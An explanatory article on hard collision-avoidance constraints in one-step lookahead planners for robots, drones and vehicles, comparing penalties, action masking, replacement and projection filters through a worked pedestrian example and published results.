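# Hard safety constraints in one-step lookahead planning among other agents

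## Planning one step ahead in a shared space

In one-step lookahead planning, a robot, vehicle or software agent predicts the situation a short moment after each action it could take, then scores that situation by estimating how well things will go from there. It carries out the best-scoring action, observes the result and starts again. When the agent shares a space with people or other machines, the best-scoring action can cause a collision. Many planners therefore use a hard constraint, a condition that an action must meet whatever its score. The planner rules out the actions that fail the condition and picks the best-scoring one from the rest.

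### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

The terms come from the study of sequential decisions, where each choice changes the situation the agent faces next. Time runs in steps of a fixed length, Δt. The state, s, is the planner's description of the situation at one step. *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner of this kind, called CADRL, for agents that exchange no messages. Its state contains the position, velocity and radius of both the planning agent (the one making the choice) and the other agent, plus the planning agent's goal, preferred speed and heading. It leaves out the other agent's goal because the planning agent can't measure it.

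An action, a, is what the agent does during one step. For a moving body, it is usually a velocity (a speed and a direction). The transition maps a state and an action to the next state, s′. The reward, R(s,a), is a number that scores what happens during the step itself, for instance 1 if the agent reaches its goal and 0 if nothing notable happens.

The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step from now and about 0.35 ten steps from now, which gives the agent a reason to hurry. The value function, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards. These symbols are close to standard, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a recent textbook, uses them in the same sense.

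If the only reward is a 1 at the goal, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, a state n steps from the goal has a value of 0.9ⁿ. A value of 0.80 then means a little over two steps to go, and a value of 0.50 means between six and seven. Chen, Liu and colleagues began training their value estimate in this way, by fitting a neural network to the discounted time that simulated agents had needed to reach the goal.

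### Two decision rules

Without a constraint, the planner chooses

a* = the action a in A(s) that maximises R(s,a) + γV(s′).

A(s) is the set of all actions physically available to the agent in state s. For each action, the planner predicts the next state s′, obtains V(s′), multiplies it by γ because s′ is one step in the future, and adds the reward for the step. V(s′) is called the leaf value because the search can be drawn as a tree and stops at s′.

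The next state s′ is uncertain, so the exact rule averages V over every possible s′, weighted by probability. Computing that average requires knowing the other agent's intentions. Chen, Liu and colleagues instead used V at a single predicted state, which assumes that the other agent keeps its recent velocity for one step.

With a hard constraint, the planner chooses

a* = the action a in A_safe(s) that maximises R(s,a) + γV(s′).

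Only the set of actions has changed. A_safe(s) is the permitted set, the actions that the constraint allows in state s. The scores are the same as before, but the planner cannot choose an action outside the set, however high its leaf value. The set depends on the state, so a velocity that is allowed on an empty pavement is excluded when somebody steps in the way. If the set is empty, the formula returns no action, and the planner needs a fallback.

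Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, includes this restriction in the rule from the start by requiring the control in each state x to belong to a given set U(x). His version minimises a cost where the one above maximises a reward, but the logic is the same. He calls the resulting behaviour the one-step lookahead policy.

### A pedestrian two metres ahead

In this example, a planning agent stands at (0,0), with distances in metres. A pedestrian at (2,0) walks straight towards it at 1 m/s, and the agent's goal is somewhere behind the pedestrian. Both are discs with a radius of 0.3 m, the size that Chen, Liu and colleagues used in one of their crossing tests. The step lasts 1 s, the discount is 0.9, and the agent has four candidate velocities. The leaf values in the table are invented for illustration.

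| Action | Velocity (m/s) | Leaf value V(s′) | Score 0 + 0.9 × V(s′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.720 |
| Sidestep | (0.5, 0.85) | 0.50 | 0.450 |
| Creep | (0.3, 0) | 0.40 | 0.360 |
| Stop | (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.405 |

No action reaches the goal within the second, so the reward is 0 in every row and the choice depends only on the leaf value. The unconstrained rule picks forward, which gains the most ground. But forward puts the agent at (1,0) after one second, where the pedestrian will also be, and their bodies touch after 0.7 s. The score does not account for the collision because the reward has no collision term and the invented leaf value measures only progress.

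The constrained rule excludes forward. The other three actions leave a gap between the agent and the pedestrian if the pedestrian keeps walking as before, and sidestep scores best among them. Stop ranks above creep, which makes some sense because creeping forward uses up room that the agent may need a second later.

### Why stop after one step

Looking further ahead would be an obvious improvement, but the first obstacle is the amount of computing it takes. In *Relational Graph Learning for Crowd Navigation*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2019) gave their simulated robot 80 actions (5 speeds in 16 directions). Looking one step ahead takes 80 predictions, while a full search covers 6,400 action sequences over two steps and 512,000 over three. To look two steps ahead, they kept only the two most promising actions at each stage.

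Other agents increase the computation further. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) studies automated trucks on a simulated motorway and points out that a grid of joint states grows exponentially with the number of surrounding vehicles. The paper's planner searches over the truck's own states and takes the forecasts for the other vehicles as given.

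A moving robot has little time to plan each move. The one-step search in CADRL compared 35 velocities and took 5.7 ms per decision with one other agent, and 62 ms in a group of ten, on an ordinary desktop processor of the time. Faster chips can now do more planning in the same time, but each added step still multiplies the computation.

Forecasts are the other obstacle, and faster chips do not remove it. Hamze and colleagues give a formula for how noise in the sensors spreads into the predicted position of another vehicle i steps ahead:

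σᵢ² = σₛ² + (iΔt)²σᵥ² + (½ i(i−1)Δt²)²σₐ²

Here σₛ, σᵥ and σₐ are the typical errors in the measured position, speed and acceleration. For i = 1 the last term is zero, so an error in acceleration does not affect the position predicted one step ahead. If the errors are 0.1 m, 0.2 m/s and 0.2 m/s² and a step lasts one second, the predicted position is off by about 0.22 m after one step and 0.85 m after three. These figures include only sensor error, not the error from drivers and walkers changing their minds.

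Those changes of mind are hard to foresee even with current methods. The forecaster in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) had lower errors than the eight established methods it was compared with on a standard set of pedestrian scenes. Its predictions were still off by 0.29 m on average, and by 0.51 m at the end of the forecast, which is nearly the combined radius of the two bodies in the example above. They were close for people walking straight, but when someone turned sharply, the forecaster predicted a gentler curve.

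According to *Look Before Leap* (2025), a one-step choice suffers only from errors in the value estimate, while a search over several steps suffers less from those and more from errors in the model that predicts the next states. Looking further ahead therefore helps when the value estimate is the less accurate of the two. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on four simulated control tasks, one of which was balancing a pole on a cart. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks fell by between 8.8% and 85.8%, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. These results show that a longer horizon is not always better, but they are little guide to the best horizon in a crowd, because the tasks used a learned model of physics.

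Planning one step ahead is common, but it is not the only sensible choice. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) notes that many learned policies for crowds still produce a single action per time step, and proposes one that plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and plans again. Hamze and colleagues search three steps ahead. Most of what holds for one-step planners also holds for these because, as Bertsekas observes, a search over several steps is a one-step search whose leaf values come from a shorter search.

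### What the leaf value has to carry

A planner that searches only one step ahead represents everything after that step with one number per action. That number has to reflect whether a pedestrian will pass or block the way, how long a detour takes, and whether the agent will have room to move two seconds from now.

Hamze and colleagues state that if V were the exact value of acting optimally from s′ onwards, a search of any length, even a single step, would give the optimal action. This result assumes that the rule and V use the same discount, and that the problem has no constraints beyond the point where the search stops. In traffic nobody can compute the exact V, because no formula describes how the other drivers behave, so planners use an estimate.

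The value estimate can be complex because it is learned before the agent has to act. Bertsekas separates off-line training, which produces the estimate and may take hours, from on-line play, which uses it to choose actions in real time. Training CADRL took under three hours, and each decision then took a few milliseconds. Bertsekas also argues that a rough estimate can be good enough, because one-step lookahead amounts to one step of Newton's method, which solves equations by successive correction, applied to the equation that defines the optimal value. In his worked example, once the estimate is fairly close, halving its error cuts the resulting loss in performance to about a quarter. This benefit is lost if the estimate starts too far off.

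Small errors can still change the agent's choice when two actions score nearly alike. In the pedestrian example, lowering the leaf value of sidestep from 0.50 to 0.44 makes the agent stop instead.

Chen, Hu and colleagues show two cases in which a one-step planner chose badly among simulated people who did not react to it. In one, it gave two opposite directions almost the same value, with a slightly higher value for the one that led to a collision a step later. In the other, a person stood near the goal. Approaching meant a small immediate penalty and a large reward one step beyond the planner's lookahead, so the robot turned away. Two-step planning avoided both mistakes. Over 500 test cases, it raised success from 93% to 96%, reduced collisions from 3% to 2%, and cut the average delay from 2.15 to 1.86 seconds. The gain in success is not much larger than the variation between training runs,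 which is about two percentage points. A decent estimate of the value of the state reached after one step had therefore already captured most of what a second step could add.

### What "hard" means

People also want robots to keep a comfortable distance, pass on the expected side and not block the view. In *Embodiment Meets Environment*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) distinguish hard constraints from soft ones for robots that feed and wash people at home. A hard constraint, such as not colliding with a human, must never be violated. A soft constraint is a preference that the robot may relax when it has to, such as not standing between a person and the television. Their controller allows a movement to fall short of any soft constraint and counts the shortfall against that movement, but it allows no shortfall on hard constraints.

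*Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* (2025) arranges the conditions in four levels. The robot first tries to satisfy all of them, including a preferred distance that depends on what each person is doing. If it can't, it drops social rules, but even at the lowest level it keeps its body from overlapping anyone else's.

Whether the designer treats a requirement as a preference or a hard constraint can determine whether the agent has any permitted action. Suppose the designer wants the agent in the example to stay at least half a metre from the pedestrian. Sidestep, creep and stop all leave less room than that, so a hard constraint would rule out all three and leave no permitted action. A preference would only lower their scores.

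The literature does not use "hard" consistently. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) rewards a walking robot for staying about 1.2 m from people and calls 0.8 m its hard safety margin. The margin enters training as a cost that must be kept low. Such a limit shapes what the robot learns but does not by itself rule out an action when the robot is choosing, whereas a hard constraint in the second decision rule does.

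Even in that strict sense, "hard" describes how the planner treats a condition and does not guarantee that accidents won't happen. *CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for robots that cross building sites. The planner treats forbidden zones as solid obstacles, so no route can enter them, but it allows routes through cautionary zones at five times the usual penalty. In 89 planning trials on recorded site data, no planned route entered a forbidden zone. In a separate test, the researchers labelled four real hazards as cautionary. With the checking module switched off, the robot's route entered the hazard every time, because the planner was following constraints that were wrong.

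Errors in sensing and forecasting leave similar gaps. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the safety of their whole system depends on how well it perceives the scene. Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2026) prove in *SANDO* that their drone's planned path is free of collisions if obstacles stay below a stated speed and size and the error in locating them stays below a stated bound. Hamze and colleagues allow some chance of failure in the safety condition itself, which requires the truck to stay safe with at least a chosen probability below one.

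The sidestep in the pedestrian example passes its check because the agent assumes the pedestrian will keep walking straight at 1 m/s. If the pedestrian instead swerves to the same side and speeds up to 1.2 m/s, they will bump into the agent within the second, even though the agent chose an action from the permitted set.

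## Three ways to treat an unsafe action: penalise it, remove it, correct it

CADRL, the one-step planner for agents that exchange no messages, began as a problem with a hard constraint. Chen and colleagues wanted an agent to reach its goal in the least expected time while keeping the distance between any two agents at or above the sum of their radii. That problem is difficult to solve directly, so they recast it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They replaced the constraint with a penalty, giving an agent that collides a reward of −0.25.

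That number is a penalty. It lowers an action's score, but a high enough leaf value can outweigh it. To keep the original condition, a designer can instead remove unsafe actions before the planner chooses, or let it choose freely and then correct an unsafe choice. The difference matters most when the unsafe action is also the most attractive one, as it is for the agent facing the pedestrian.

### How CADRL penalises collisions

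The reward in CADRL depends on the clearance, the smallest gap between the two agents' bodies during the step. A clearance below zero is a collision and gives −0.25, reaching the goal gives 1, and an uneventful step gives 0. Passing within 0.2 m is also penalised, but the printed formula, −0.1 − d/2 for a clearance of d metres, gives a larger penalty at 0.19 m than at 0.01 m. The second minus sign should presumably be a plus, which would make the penalty shrink from 0.1 at contact to zero at 0.2 m.

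CADRL adds this reward to the discounted leaf value of each candidate velocity and picks the candidate with the highest total, as in the unconstrained rule. It forecasts the other agent's motion one second ahead from that agent's average velocity over the past half second, which helps keep the two agents from oscillating. Of the 35 candidate velocities, 25 come from a fixed recipe, such as heading straight for the goal, and 10 are random. With several neighbours, the agent scores each candidate once per neighbour, keeps the lowest score, and picks the candidate whose lowest score is highest. This allows a value network trained on pairs of agents to be used in a group, though Chen and colleagues call it only an approximation.

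The network first learned from 500 journeys generated by ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a rule by which each agent takes the collision-free velocity closest to the one it prefers. Pairs of simulated agents then practised with each other for 1,000 rounds. In this stage, the training procedure applied a second penalty, subtracting 0.1 from an agent's value if it lost less than a second on its journey while the other lost more than two. Without this penalty, agents often drove straight at their goals and left the other to give way.

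Chen and colleagues then compared CADRL with ORCA on 100 random test cases for each group size. Extra time in the table is the delay relative to driving straight to the goal at the preferred speed.

| Agents | Average extra time, ORCA (s) | Average extra time, CADRL (s) | Average smallest gap, ORCA (m) | Average smallest gap, CADRL (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.122 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.120 | 0.192 |
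| 6 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.110 | 0.171 |

ORCA and CADRL had nearly the same median delay, and most of CADRL's gain came from the difficult cases. With eight agents, the 90th-percentile delay was 1.84 s for ORCA and 1.01 s for CADRL. CADRL was slightly slower at some crossing angles because it kept 0.2 m away from other agents.

ORCA has a hard rule but no estimate of the future, so the comparison mixes two differences. The learned value is more likely than the penalty to explain the saved time, so the result doesn't show that penalties work better than constraints. The table also gives average gaps, which are a poor measure of how often agents collided.

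### When the penalty is too small

In the pedestrian example, forward has a leaf value of 0.80 and causes a collision. CADRL's formula gives it −0.25 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.47. Sidestep leaves a clearance of 0.39 m, incurs no penalty and scores 0.45, so the planner chooses forward and the robot hits the pedestrian.

With a discount of 0.9 per second, arriving about four seconds later would lower the agent's value from 0.72 to 0.47. A penalty of 0.25 therefore makes a collision worthwhile if it saves more than four seconds. A trained value network may well avoid this problem by giving a low value to states in which two bodies overlap, but the formula doesn't require it to.

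The result depends on adding the leaf value to every candidate, including those that collide, as the published algorithm does. If a collision instead ends the episode and the state after it has a value of 0, forward scores −0.25 and comes last. Anyone who implements a collision penalty has to choose between these two rules.

Ending the episode settles the case of a certain collision. Most dangerous actions are only risky, however. Suppose that forward causes a collision with probability p, and that a collision ends the episode. Its expected score is then

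(1 − p) × 0.72 − p × 0.25 = 0.72 − 0.97p.

This is above sidestep's 0.45 for every p below about 0.28, so the planner would accept a one-in-four chance of hitting someone rather than take a detour.

A larger penalty lowers that threshold. To make the planner reject forward whenever p exceeds 0.01, the designer sets the penalty r so that the two actions tie at p = 0.01. This gives r = 0.27/0.01 − 0.72, or about 26, roughly a hundred times CADRL's figure. But the limit of 0.01 holds only in this state. If the best safe alternative scored 0.05 instead of 0.45, the same penalty would let the planner accept a collision probability of about 0.025. Under a fixed penalty, the collision risk the planner accepts therefore depends on how much it stands to gain.

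### Why very large penalties are hard to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, applied this reasoning to the accident rates required in road traffic. Their learner receives −r for a drive that ends in an accident and between −1 and 1 for any other drive. Accidents with probability p lower the average reward by p × r. If that product is small, the learner may do better by driving recklessly and completing more overtaking manoeuvres. To keep accidents rarer than p, r must be much larger than 1/p. Their example value for p is one in a billion.

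Such penalties make learning very slow because the learner sees only samples, in which nearly all drives bring an ordinary reward and a very few bring an enormous loss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the variance of the reward, its spread around the average, grows roughly as p × r². For the pedestrian example, the last column shows how many trials of the forward action are needed to estimate its average score to within a typical error of 0.1.

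| Highest acceptable collision probability | Penalty needed | Variance of the score | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26 | 7.2 | about 720 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,700 | 730 | about 73,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 270 million | 73 million | about 7.3 billion |

Making accidents a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as many trials. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, so that the learner trains only on the deviation from it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline is then just as hard to estimate. Whatever the method, if the chance of an accident on each drive is p, a learner needs about 1/p drives on average before its first accident.

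They took safety out of the learning problem. A learned part of the system sets the car's aims, including a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle or go first. A conventional planner, which involves no learning, turns those aims into a path for the next second. It minimises a cost based on the aims, subject to hard constraints that keep the car on the road and away from where other vehicles will be at about the same moment. The learned part can therefore make poor decisions about comfort or timing without making the path unsafe.

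They tested this design in simulation on a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides of a junction and many must cross to the other side. They describe the test as a demonstration, because it relied on proprietary software and had no comparison with other methods. The case for the design therefore rests on the argument about variance.

That argument applies to learning from sampled outcomes. A planner that computes collisions geometrically when it chooses an action, as CADRL does for the next second, can use a penalty of any size in that calculation without adding noise.

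Where a model supplies collision probabilities, a constraint can state the acceptable risk directly. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present a software library for such constraints in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. For each action in each state, the library computes the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The designer sets a threshold, and the library permits the actions whose risk does not exceed it. One of their code samples uses a threshold of 0.05 over 15 steps. With a threshold of 0.01, a planner using such a filter would reject the forward action whenever its risk exceeded 0.01, regardless of the leaf values.

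### Masking, replacement and projection

A safety filter, which some authors call a shield, stops an agent from executing unsafe actions. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sorted 47 published methods by what their filters do.

Masking is the constrained decision rule already described, which removes unsafe actions before the planner chooses. With replacement and projection, the planner chooses freely, and a filter then changes the choice if it is unsafe. Replacement swaps it for some permitted action, which may be a fixed fallback such as braking or a random draw from the permitted set. Projection swaps it for the closest permitted action, measured by the distance between the actions themselves, for instance the difference between two velocities.

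In the pedestrian example, all three prevent the collision, but they lead to different actions.

| Treatment of forward | Action carried out | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Sidestep | 0.450 |
| Replacement by a fixed fallback | Stop | 0.405 |
| Replacement at random | Sidestep, creep or stop | 0.405 on average |
| Projection | Creep | 0.360 |

Projection picks creep because its velocity differs from forward's by 0.7 m/s, compared with 0.99 m/s for sidestep and 1 m/s for stop. But creep has the lowest score of the permitted actions. The difference between two velocities doesn't measure the difference between their outcomes, and slowing down in front of an oncoming pedestrian is much more like walking on than like walking around them.

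The situation is worse in the next second. After creeping, the agent stands at 0.3 m and the pedestrian at 1 m, which leaves 10 cm between their bodies. If the pedestrian keeps walking, standing still leads to contact within a tenth of a second. Sidestepping at full speed also ends in a collision because the agent can't clear the pedestrian's path in time. The agent has to back away, either straight back at 0.9 m/s or more, or diagonally backwards, and none of the four original actions does that.

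Krasowski and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiments. Projection moves an unsafe action to the edge of the permitted set, and the next state often had a small permitted set. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the filter had little left to choose from. They suggest moving the action to a point some distance inside the edge instead.

Giving the agent a finer choice of velocities would not fix this. If it could move in any direction at up to 1 m/s, the permitted velocities would be those that differ from the forward velocity by at least 0.6 m/s. Braking to 0.4 m/s would then be exactly as close to forward as turning just far enough at full speed, so projection would not favour the turn, even though the turn gets the agent past the pedestrian.

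Masking is the natural choice for a one-step planner with a list of candidate actions, because the planner has already scored the alternatives. It can check the actions in order from the highest score and take the first one that passes, which gives the same result as checking them all. Replacement can do the same if the filter can see the scores. Pranger and Könighofer mention this as one way to set up their post-shield, which acts after the agent has chosen. Their pre-shield, which acts before the choice, is a mask.

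Projection makes more sense when there is no list of scored actions. Many learned controllers are neural networks that output one velocity without scoring the others. The filter then has only that velocity to work with, and a small change to it is a reasonable guess at what the network would have output instead.

### Projection on a flying robot

*NavRL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a filter of this kind on a small drone. A neural network proposes a velocity, and the filter checks whether it lies in the velocity obstacle of any nearby object, which is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision within a stated time if the object kept its own velocity. If the proposed velocity is outside all of these sets, it goes to the motors unchanged.

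If the proposed velocity lies inside one or more of the unsafe regions, the filter computes the smallest change in velocity that would escape each one. Each change defines a flat boundary in the space of velocities, and the filter allows only the far side of it. The filter then looks for the velocity closest to the proposal that is on the allowed side of every boundary and within the drone's speed limits. Because the boundaries are flat, this takes only 2 ms on a desktop computer and 16 ms on the drone's own. But flat boundaries also rule out some safe velocities, and they rule out more as the number of obstacles grows. Xu and colleagues accept this because the network rarely proposes anything unsafe.

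Xu and colleagues tested the drone with and without the filter in simulated spaces of 20 by 40 m, with 20 flights in each. The filter cut the average number of collisions per flight from 0.95 to 0.65 among fixed obstacles, from 2.70 to 0.85 among moving obstacles, and from 4.60 to 2.10 in a mixture of both. They made these spaces much more crowded than real ones, and the drone had no collisions in their physical flights among walking people. Collisions can still happen when the filter forbids every velocity it classifies as unsafe, because moving obstacles can change their velocity after the check, and in a dense crowd there may be no velocity on the allowed side of every boundary.

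NavRL trained its network with rewards that encouraged it to keep away from obstacles, and added the filter only at deployment. Training with the filter on would have avoided collisions from the start, but it creates another difficulty.

### What a learner should record

Suppose a network in training proposes forward and the filter carries out stop. The agent stays safe, and the learning algorithm then has to update the network from a record of what happened. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record:

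- The naive record lists forward, together with the reward and the next state that came from stopping.
- The penalised record is the same but subtracts an amount because the filter had to step in.
- The safe-action record lists stop, the action that the agent really performed.
- The fourth option stores both the penalised record and the safe-action record.

The naive record is misleading because it attributes the results of stopping to *forward*. Its one advantage is that it meets the assumption, made by some learning algorithms, that every recorded action came from the current network. Recording *stop* would violate that assumption, because the network did not choose it.

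Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on two standard control tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, and holding a simulated quadrotor at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. They ran five learning algorithms with ten random starts each. All filters used the same set of safe states, so any difference came from how the filters treated unsafe actions.

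The unfiltered learners still violated the safety limits after their performance had levelled off, while the filtered ones never did. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random permitted ones earned the highest average reward and required intervention less often than projection. Masking did well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. Its version for continuous actions could only represent the permitted set as a box centred on the middle of the full range, so it probably discarded many safe actions.

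The penalised record worked best with both replacement and projection. It led to the fewest interventions and a higher average reward than the unfiltered learners achieved. Safe-action records helped with projection but did harm with replacement, probably because a random replacement can be very different from anything the network would have proposed.

On this evidence, Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement for continuous actions and consider masking easy and effective when there is a list of actions. They advise against projection unless the designer already has the necessary equations, partly because small numerical errors sometimes left it without a solution. The ranking may not apply to shared spaces, because neither task contained another agent. It also concerns how well networks learn. Random replacement helps training by making a network explore more widely, but a robot in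 a corridor gains nothing from taking a random permitted action when it could take the best one.

### What penalties do better

The success of the penalised record shows that a penalty and a hard constraint can work together. The filter guarantees safety during training, and the penalty trains the network not to rely on the filter.

Penalties can also vary with how bad an action is. Creeping to within 10 cm of a pedestrian is unpleasant for the pedestrian but isn't a collision. With the sign corrected, CADRL's formula deducts 0.05 for it, so creep scores 0.31 and drops further behind stop. A hard constraint that forbids only contact doesn't distinguish creep from an action that keeps well clear.

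More importantly, a planner with penalties always has an action to carry out. In the state after creeping, all four candidate actions lead to a collision. Masking removes all of them, but a planner with penalties can still choose the one with the highest score. If the penalty reflects the severity of the collision, that action may well be the least harmful.

Designers of hard filters also have to handle situations where no action is permitted, and several do so by bringing penalties back in. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, the pre-shield permits the lowest-risk actions when none meets the threshold. Other filters use slack variables, which let the planner break a constraint by some amount for a large penalty. The constraint is then hard only as long as the planner can satisfy it. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds slack variables to a crowd-navigation filter because fast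 obstacles that don't avoid the robot can leave it without a permitted action.

The last advantage of a penalty is that it doesn't require an explicit model. Krasowski and colleagues point out that an agent can learn from experience which actions are dangerous, while a provable filter requires a model, in advance, of how the system and its surroundings can behave. Pranger and Könighofer describe building such a model as the main remaining obstacle to using their library. This advantage is smaller for a one-step planner, which already predicts the next state for every action and can use the same prediction to check for collisions. Learning from experience also requires some collisions to happen, so Krasowski and colleagues consider penalties best suited to settings where an unsafe action does no great damage.

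### Training with the filter in place

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 deals with a problem that Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, call policy–filter mismatch. If the filter often changes the actions the network proposes, the robot ends up in situations that the network would not have reached by itself and may not have learned to handle.

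One remedy is to make the filter differentiable, so that training can calculate how a small change in the network's output would change the filtered action. The network then learns to make proposals that lead to good actions after correction. Ju and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot this way, with an additional loss that trains the network to need fewer corrections. The robot fell less often when pushed and on uneven ground. The simulation had no other agents, so the result shows only that the training method works.

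Wang and colleagues applied the idea to crowds with a method called DiffCVaR. Their network outputs a proposed movement and also sets how much risk to accept from each nearby person and how much extra distance to keep. The filter then finds the movement closest to the proposed one that meets those limits. In 500 test runs among 20 moving obstacles, a network with no filter reached its goal 58.2% of the time. Adding a filter after training raised this to 65.0%. BarrierNet, an earlier method that trains with a differentiable filter but does not account for uncertainty about how obstacles will move, reached 83.2%, and DiffCVaR reached 97.0%.

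Part of that gain probably did not come from the filter. When Wang and colleagues removed the filter but kept the network's more elaborate representation of the crowd, the robot still succeeded in 80.4% of runs. The simulator also gave the filter the true probabilities of the obstacles' movements, which no real robot would have. The 97% is still a good experimental result, but the paper's proof does little to support it. The proof sets a lower limit on the probability of staying safe, and because the tests allowed a total risk of 0.5 in every 0.1 s step, that limit is close to zero after a few seconds.

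Another approach is to train a network using the filter, then run the network without it. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) do this in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* because a filter that coordinates a whole team needs the state and intended action of every robot, and the number of constraints grows with the square of the team's size. For 20 robots, each joint correction took 16.9 ms, about a third of the time available for a decision. The trained network took 0.6 ms per robot and needed no communication.

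A standard learning algorithm trained with the filter collided in 98.3% of episodes when the filter was switched off after training. The cause was the naive record, in which many different proposals led to the same corrected action, so the algorithm learned that unsafe proposals turn out well. The data also contained hardly any near-collisions, because the filter had prevented them.

Gadipudi and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The network learned only from the actions that the robots actually carried out, which by itself reduced collisions to 8.0%. They also generated artificial situations in which robots were about to collide, used the filter to find the right action in each, and trained the network to imitate those actions. This second change, known as distillation, had a larger effect. With it, the collision rate in the same setting was zero, even for the algorithm that had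 previously failed in 98.3% of episodes.

Across six settings with one or three robots, networks given information only about a robot's immediate surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. CBF-RL, a 2025 method that trains with the same filter and adds a penalty for approaching a constraint, had collisions in up to 44% of episodes in those settings. Gadipudi and colleagues then tested networks trained with three robots on larger teams. Teams of up to eight robots had no collisions, and teams of 20 in random layouts had a collision rate of 3.3%. In 17 of 18 flights with real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

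Even a perfect score over 1,800 episodes is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of about one in 600. The distilled network also has no permitted set. It has learned to imitate a system that rules out unsafe actions, but nothing checks the velocity it outputs in situations unlike those in its training.

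## Computing which actions are permitted

A planner with a hard constraint has to identify which actions would cause a collision before it compares the actions' scores. For two discs that move at constant velocity, a short calculation determines exactly whether they will collide. Most geometric methods either repeat that calculation for each candidate action or work out in advance which velocities would cause a collision.

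### The smallest gap during one step

Whether two bodies meet depends only on how they move relative to each other. Let x be the other agent's position minus the planning agent's, and let w be the other agent's velocity minus the planning agent's. After t seconds, the vector between their centres is x + tw, and it is shortest at

t* = −(x · w) / |w|².

The product x · w multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results, and |w| is the relative speed. A one-step planner needs the closest approach within the step, so it uses 0 if t* is negative and Δt if t* falls after the end of the step. If the relative speed is zero, the gap doesn't change and any time will do. The clearance is then

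|x + t*w| − D,

where D is the sum of the two radii. In the pedestrian example, x is (2, 0), D is 0.6 m and the step lasts 1 s.

| Action | Relative velocity w (m/s) | Closest approach t* (s) | Time used (s) | Distance between centres (m) | Clearance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | (−2, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Sidestep | (−1.5, −0.85) | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Creep | (−1.3, 0) | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
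| Stop | (−1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Forward has a negative clearance, and the bodies touch after 0.7 s, when the centres are 0.6 m apart. The other three actions pass.

Every row uses the end of the step, so a planner that checked only the final positions would get the same answers here. With a faster neighbour, it could miss a collision. If the pedestrian were a jogger approaching at 2 m/s while the agent walks forward, the jogger's centre would be 1 m behind the agent's after one second, an apparent clearance of 0.40 m, but the two would have collided after 0.47 s. For bodies of this size, an end-of-step check can miss a head-on collision whenever the two close by more than 1.2 m per step. It can miss glancing contacts at lower speeds because they are over sooner. Shorter steps make the problem rarer, but the formula for t* removes it with almost no extra computation.

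### Velocity obstacles

Fiorini and Shiller (1998), in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles*, describe all the forbidden velocities at once, so a planner can locate the safe ones without testing velocities one at a time. They shrink the robot to a point and enlarge the other body by the robot's radius. Two straight lines from the point, each just touching the enlarged body, bound a region called the collision cone. If the robot's velocity relative to the other body points into the cone, the two will eventually collide. Shifting the cone by the other body's velocity gives the velocity obstacle.

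In the pedestrian example, the enlarged body has a radius of 0.6 m and its centre is 2 m away, so the cone extends about 17.5° to either side of the line to that centre. Sidestep gives a relative velocity 29.5° off that line, which is outside the cone, so it is safe. The other three actions give relative velocities that point straight at the pedestrian, so they lie in the velocity obstacle.

The one-step test permitted creep and stop because it looked only one second ahead. If the pedestrian keeps walking, contact comes after 1.08 s with creep and after 1.4 s with stop. The original cone has no time limit, so, as Fiorini and Shiller point out, it excludes even velocities that would cause a collision so much later that the robot could easily change course first. They suggest considering only obstacles with an imminent collision. Later versions instead remove the part of the cone where the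 collision would come after a chosen horizon, τ.

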